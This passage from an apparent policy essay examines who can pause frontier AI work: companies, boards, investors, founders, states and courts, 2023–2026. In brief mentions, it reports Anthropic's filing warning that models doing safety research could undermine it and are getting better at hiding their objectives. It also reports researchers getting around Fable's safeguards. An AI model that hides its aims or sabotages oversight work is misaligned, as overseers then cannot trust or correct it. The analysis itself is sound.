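No company announced a pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he did not see how a pause could work without governments. In April Google combined its two AI laboratories to speed up its work. In May it announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, which it later said beat GPT-4 on most tests.

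For a while, OpenAI may have unintentionally complied with the call for a pause. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". Outsiders had only Altman's word for this, and OpenAI could have changed its plans at any time. It also kept developing products based on GPT-4.

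In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the campaign, said he had never expected an immediate pause but had wanted to make it respectable to discuss one. In The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*, he blamed the companies' refusal to pause on competition, which he called "a race to the bottom". Tegmark now wanted AI companies to need approval from an agency like the FDA. He also rejected the claim that China made regulation pointless, arguing that the Chinese government had been stricter with its technology companies than the American government had.

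In May 2023, Altman and other industry leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit them to any action, so their agreement about the danger did not lead to a pause. This is some evidence against the view that consensus matters more than ownership, though the leaders may have believed that AI was dangerous in the long run without believing that the next model was.

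Governments could stop a product when an existing law applied. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked its chatbot, ChatGPT, in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and age checks. The order did not restrict the training of new models, but it shows that a private owner will obey a halt backed by law.

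### Altman's licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked Congress to regulate his own industry. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the Senate hearing, he suggested that the government consider "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) adds that he wanted an American or global agency that could withdraw licences. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports that he wanted the agency to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. Altman also told the senators that a nonprofit governed OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed him that November, but he soon returned.

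Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM sold AI to other businesses and was not competing to build the largest models, so each witness proposed a rule that suited their employer fairly well. Senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and some people called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing later that month.

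Critics saw the licensing proposal as an attempt at regulatory capture. A hypothetical licence costing $10 million in legal fees and testing would equal a tenth of the cost of a $100 million training run, but twice the entire budget of a start-up with $5 million. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, warned that burdensome rules could keep out small companies without making anyone safer. That October Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. Meta also had an interest, because it gave away its models for anyone to download, and licensing might have stopped it.

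OpenAI replied that its proposal would exempt companies and open-source projects below a high threshold. Hinton pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which did not fit the idea that large companies had invented it. Bengio, a university professor, also favoured regulation. These replies show that people could support licensing without a commercial motive, but not that OpenAI lacked one. A company with such a motive can still support a rule that benefits the public, as DuPont did when it backed limits on CFCs.

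OpenAI's conduct fits neither account neatly. In 2022 it lobbied to keep general-purpose models from automatically counting as high-risk under the European Union's planned AI law. By May 2025, Altman was asking the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). If OpenAI had wanted a licence to keep out rivals, it should have kept asking for one. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was willing to accept a licence in principle when no bill existed, and became less willing as competition grew and Washington lost interest in strict rules.

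Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a plan for a licensing body in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. That October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to notify the government before training models above a very high computing threshold and to share their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, and notes that it never told companies which tests to run. The order did not require companies to get permission either. President Trump cancelled it in January 2025.

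Ball opposes a central regulator, partly for political reasons, and suggests private oversight bodies that the government would authorise and supervise. A developer that joined one and met its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The liability cap of 1957 gave nuclear companies a similar inducement, but they still needed a licence, whereas an AI developer could decline to join and accept the ordinary risk of being sued. The oversight bodies would also compete for developers' business, which might tempt them to be lenient. Ball's safeguards against this rely on the government to watch the bodies closely.

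### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill that was weaker than a licensing scheme because developers would not have needed approval before training a model. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took a very large amount of computing power to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules.

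OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that the federal government should set safety rules for frontier AI. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta argued that it would discourage developers from releasing models openly. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted many of them. He dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill.

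Investors fought SB 1047, although most of the companies they owned were far too small for it to cover. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator argued that fear of lawsuits would stop large developers from giving away the models that start-ups build on. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor to sign the bill, several of them against their employers' position. Private ownership did not give the industry a single view on the bill, just as it had not on gene-edited babies.

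The legislature passed SB 1047 by large margins in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. Ball also criticizes such thresholds, arguing that models improve so fast that a limit set for today's frontier will soon cover ordinary companies. Ball would regulate the leading firms as a whole, including their internal practices.

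Newsom's veto message also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The state did not own them, but it depended on their taxes and jobs, which gave it a weaker form of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. Lobbying probably influenced Newsom, though prominent politicians and academics had also opposed the bill, and he signed a narrower law a year later. The outcome depended on one official, as it had when Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, but this time the official declined to restrain private developers rather than a government programme.

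### The Council of Europe's convention

In the same month as the veto, the first binding international treaty on AI opened for signature. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, had negotiated it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among those that signed on the first day.

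The convention requires governments to apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The United States, which took part in the negotiations as an observer, had wanted the convention to cover the private sector only in countries that opted in. Under the compromise, each government must either apply the same rules to all other companies or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen.

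The Council of Europe's convention also leaves out national defence and most research and development, so it would not limit the training of a new frontier model by a company or an army. A government must apply the full rules to its tax office's chatbot, but it can choose lighter measures for a company that sells the same chatbot to banks. Klyman and Piliero suggest a stricter precedent, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space.

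## Investors, boards and founders as limits on AI companies, 2015–2026

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, no law or treaty required an American company to get permission before training a frontier model. The people who controlled each company decided whether to stop training. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had worried that investors would resist stopping, and both companies adopted unusual structures to limit investors' power. Google and Meta have more ordinary structures, though founders hold about half the votes or more at each company.

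### OpenAI's profit cap

As a charity, OpenAI had no owners. In 2019 it created a company that it controlled and limited what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the charity would receive anything beyond that.

The cap on OpenAI investors' returns took effect only once an investment had grown a hundredfold. Before then, investors stood to lose as much from a delay as they would have without a cap, so it gave them little reason to accept delays. The cap mattered less than who controlled the company. The charity's board also governed the company, and its directors had a legal duty to the charity's mission of making sure that very advanced AI benefited humanity. OpenAI warned investors to think of their money almost as a donation.

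### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, because three had left that year without being replaced. On Friday 17 November four of the six, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three directors from outside the company, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Four directors were legally able to dismiss Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, and no investor had the legal power to reverse their decision. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and its executives learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. The four directors could also have ordered OpenAI to stop training models.

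The directors could not make anyone stay, however. By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Many employees had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres that OpenAI used, so it could have continued much of the work itself. Altman returned within five days. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

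Much of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could leave. The owner of a prison, to use Hart and colleagues' example, still has the building if the guards resign. OpenAI's staff had another employer to go to within three days, whereas physicists who disliked the Army's terms in 1942 had nowhere else to work on a bomb.

A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its authority and because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. The crisis therefore did not directly test whether a board could pause work for safety reasons. The directors also explained themselves badly. Staff might have accepted a halt if the board had shown them evidence of danger, but in a long halt the board would still have had to worry about rivals hiring them.

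### The conditions of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the charity would no longer control the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. The new structure also removed the cap on investors' profits.

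The attorneys general set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it.

On paper, this is a stronger power to stop a release than most companies have. But seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the change, which weakens that power. The exception was Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee. The states gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. If staff and investors opposed a halt, the committee would also face the problem the board faced in 2023.

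The states could demand these terms only because OpenAI had started as a charity. They had no similar power over Anthropic, Google or Meta.

### Founder control at Google and Meta

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, can therefore order DeepMind to stop or continue its work. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's votes.

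At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of the shares but controls more than half of the votes. Other shareholders could not outvote him, whether he wanted to pause a model or refused to. American courts give directors wide discretion, so Meta could defend a delay as good for the business in the long run. But no trust, charity or outside body is responsible for asking for a delay.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

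Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, but under Delaware law only shareholders, not the people an accident might harm, can sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit. Anthropic therefore created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose most of its directors. Before the company sold shares to the public, the Trust could fill four of the seven board seats (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Common shareholders filled two, and preferred shareholders filled one.

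Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its first public share sale, described a second source of control. A company owned by the seven founders would hold one special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The founders could then elect every director the Trust did not choose. Outside investors would no longer elect a director of their own, so they would have less formal power after the sale than before it.

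The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder held about 240 million ordinary shares, and that the founders' shares together made up roughly a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which they can do without losing the special share. That share lapses if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the special share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. Otherwise, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

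The table shows who could order or block a pause after the share sale:

| Who | Power over a pause |
|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model |
| Board | Can overrule or replace the chief executive |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors, but does not manage the company or set its strategy |
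| The seven founders | Elect the other directors and decide most shareholder votes |
| Public shareholders | Can sell their shares, but normally cannot win a vote |
| Google, Amazon and other partners | Mostly hold shares without votes, but supply money and computing |

The Trust also has direct power over whether Anthropic goes ahead in some cases. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. A check is sensible here because every developer in a race can make that argument.

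Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other founders would meet little formal resistance if they wanted a pause, but a pause they opposed would be much harder. The Trust's directors could order one, but the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's employees have a special class of shares that votes on certain matters, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety. Its four members in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former central banker and a physicist.

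Ordinary shareholders can rarely force Anthropic to respect the Trust. To enforce the trust agreement in court, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the case. Anthropic expects a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. Sharma points out that the trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement, but an unhappy shareholder's complaint would most likely be about them.

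### What the filing says about risk and money

Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its description of the risks takes up 93 pages of a 335-page filing, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts its length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Some of the warnings concern the company's ability to notice danger. AI models write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a model with bad aims could undermine that work. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

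Companies publish such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings may also make a pause easier, because shareholders who had been told that safety measures could slow the company's growth would struggle to claim that a delay surprised them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic put off training a new base model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft. This is good evidence that a private developer can delay frontier training without a government order. But the delay protected Anthropic's most valuable property, so it shows little about whether the company would wait as long to prevent harm to other people.

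Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on 19 November. According to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a simultaneous private sale. Mowshowitz says it already had $131 billion. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, implies costs of roughly $15 billion a quarter. Three months without any revenue would therefore have used up about 6% of the combined $248 billion.

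A longer halt in building models would be expensive for Anthropic because of the contracts it has signed to build future ones. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the October filing disclosed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. By the time of the share sale, EconoTimes put all of Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing quickly.

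Some investors without votes therefore have influence through these contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, also offered to lend Anthropic money for the rent and bought about $1 billion of its shares. Neither company can order Anthropic to release a model, but a pause that cut Anthropic's revenue might make its funding smaller or more expensive. Sharma recommends that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, so they know whether they could afford to stop.

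### Promises to halt

Control over a company matters less if its leaders have bound themselves in advance. OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, pledging to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first. From 2023 the leading companies published more detailed frameworks to explain what they would do if tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the four in the table, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

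| Company | Early promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind | 2026: no commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | 2023: no release above "medium" risk, and no further development above "high", after safeguards | 2025: release at "high" with enough safeguards; may relax them if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
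| Google DeepMind | 2024: hold back development or release, or take other steps, if protections are not ready | 2025: may follow the framework only if other developers adopt similar rules |
| Meta | 2025: no release at "high" risk; stop development at "critical" | |

Anthropic's original promise to pause was the clearest, so its withdrawal is the most informative. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces the change through several versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and safety goals that Anthropic called nonbinding.

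Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that each weakening came at a higher valuation. This pattern is weak evidence that investors caused the changes, because the valuations of leading AI companies rose for most of this period whatever their policies. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead.

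OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave similar reasons for their own changes. Before using its exception, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce publicly that it was relaxing its requirements and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Even with these limits, a promise that depends on rivals' behaviour is weakest when companies are racing each other, which is when people most need it. The companies had also written the promises themselves and could change them without anyone's permission.

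### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). On 28 July employees of several companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They did not call for an immediate slowdown. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, none of whom had signed the 2023 pause letter.

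Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 signatures a few days later, a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an early count in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. In 2023, more than 90% of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign unless Altman was reinstated. The figures are not directly comparable, since many people who agreed with the letter may not have signed it, but there was no sign in 2026 that staff would threaten to leave to force a slowdown.

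On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and strengthen its safety measures. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. In November Amodei proposed a law to make this happen. According to Mowshowitz, the October filing shows that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would not slow its development alone.

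This position is consistent, even if it is also convenient. Suppose two firms each decide whether to pause. These invented numbers show how much one firm values each outcome:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm pauses** | 8 | 1 |
| **Firm continues** | 7 | 4 |

The firm's best outcome is a joint pause, and its worst is pausing alone. Pausing is the better choice only if the firm thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to pause. At exactly 75%, both choices have an expected payoff of 6.25. Suppose there are four rivals, any one of which can spoil the pause by continuing, and each is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others. The chance that all four pause is only 66%, so the firm continues, even though every firm would prefer a general pause.

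Better information about rivals could solve this problem, which is why verification matters to companies as well as to states. If the firm assigned a value of 10 instead of 7 to continuing while its rival paused, information would not be enough. It would continue whatever it expected the rival to do, and only a penalty could make it stop. We cannot tell from a firm's public statements in favour of a pause which kind of firm it is.

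An AI company that falls behind can lose business, because its customers can quickly move to another model. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026 but that the company struggled relative to OpenAI, partly because the quality of its models had dropped for a time. Anthropic's business plan also depends on using AI to speed up AI research, and the company warns in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

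Another reason for Amodei not to stop alone is that a less careful developer might take the lead. He wrote in September that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument may be right, but it lets a company continue however dangerous the work becomes, as long as the company believes somebody else is worse.

### Competition law and a joint pause

If no AI company will stop alone, they could agree to stop together, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to offer customers less is a classic example. A company may still decide on its own to slow down.

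On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They accused the companies of making an illegal agreement through their public statements (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), and argued that slower progress would give customers less for their money. Amodei had written that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He thought coordination would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

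The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had made an agreement, and four executives who praise the same idea on the same day may not have committed to anything. But earlier cases suggest that good intentions would not be a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

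Agreements between companies to delay a technology also warrant some suspicion, because they can protect the companies from the cost of making their products safer. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would reduce air pollution. The carmakers settled the case without admitting they had done so.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), lawyers and other contributors debated whether existing law can distinguish real, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether companies need clearer guidance. Sharing test results or agreeing on a security standard is probably easier to defend than agreeing not to release new models before a set date. The uncertainty discourages cooperation because a company that loses an antitrust case can owe its customers three times their losses.

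Competition law makes it harder for the companies to set limits together, but they can more safely ask the government to set them. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The employees' letter was a request of this kind. Governments also set the limits on CFCs for DuPont and its rivals, so the companies did not have to agree among themselves to make less.

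### Safety as a selling point

Amodei argues that companies can succeed commercially while competing to be safer. Businesses that use AI to write software or handle private records want models that follow instructions and do not leak information. A developer whose model destroys a customer's data may lose that customer, and Anthropic's filing lists safety incidents and damage to its reputation among the threats to its business. Hausman's finding on reactor safety is consistent with this argument.

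The filing says that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm Anthropic even if its own models had not caused it. Such a risk, like the shared liability of American reactor owners, gives a company a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful, and perhaps to support a law that requires them to be.

But Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that safety measures may slow it down compared with its competitors and reduce its revenue growth. In 2026 it lost government business because it refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

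The profit motive gives companies the least reason to be careful about the largest disasters, because shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If an accident did $15 trillion of damage, the shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion would bear at most a tenth of the loss. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

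## Laws, orders and lobbying over private AI companies, 2025–2026

The government, like founders, boards and investors, could stop an AI company. In June 2026 the American government forced a leading developer to take its two newest models off the market within hours, even though there was no licensing law. This contrasts with Klyman and Piliero's 2024 argument that private development makes AI much harder to control than nuclear weapons.

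### The export order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that invited developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before other outside partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The original proposal had a 90-day review period, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

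A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards to keep it from helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

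On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the licence requirement as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

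The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Such letters take effect at once and without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had often used them to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June letter relied on two provisions. One lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, according to HEAL Security, and the other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

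Lawyers doubted that either provision was that broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the letter covered nearly all foreigners. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. A user abroad sends a question to an American server and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, but the department's rules did not count potential access to a technology as a release of it.

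In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the order's legal basis plausible but noted that the House of Representatives had felt it necessary in January to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

The two sides disagreed about the danger and about what had happened before the letter. Sacks said that the technique made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had not taken the request seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had asked the company to remove Fable within 90 minutes,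 and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

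Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, though the company had a stake in the result. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter because the law did not require a review.

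The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Access to Fable returned the next day. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) describes the terms in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious use. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

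The company also added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, and staff and computing power to help test them. The government obtained these conditions, which were much like those of a licence, in 18 days.

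The order restricted who could use the models but did not forbid Anthropic to train a better one. It worked only because nobody could download the models, which ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. It did nothing to restrict Kimi K2.7. Private ownership was therefore less of an obstacle to control than publication or a foreign location would have been.

Anthropic was also preparing its share sale. A long fight with the government might have alarmed investors, so the company's need for their money may have made it easier for the government to control.

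Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). If Europe does, an American order will apply to fewer of the leading models, and an international agreement will need more parties.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). Fortune (2026) reported that government testers examined the model and that OpenAI made changes that Altman did not describe in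 detail. The public got access on 9 July.

The legal status of this delay was unclear. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but also a White House official who said "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI had begun discussing the release with officials before the Anthropic order, so fear of similar treatment was probably not its only reason to agree. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The bureau's ability to fall back on an order makes its requests less voluntary.

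Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, similarly complained that the country had informal licensing without consistent rules or public transparency (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

### The "supply-chain risk" label

The Defense Department had already tried to get Anthropic to allow the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In March 2026, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

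Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each designation. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the department had reason to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it.

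Anthropic said the label had cost it billions of dollars in business. It kept the two restrictions, so the government could punish a private developer but could not make it supply what the government wanted. A state laboratory would have found it harder to refuse. The state wanted fewer limits than the company did, so public control would not necessarily have meant more caution in this case. The government owned no part of Anthropic, but it was a military customer, which gave it a conflict of interest similar to that of a government regulating a company it owns.

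### The NSA and AI research on codes

In early December 2026, according to the news site Digg, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

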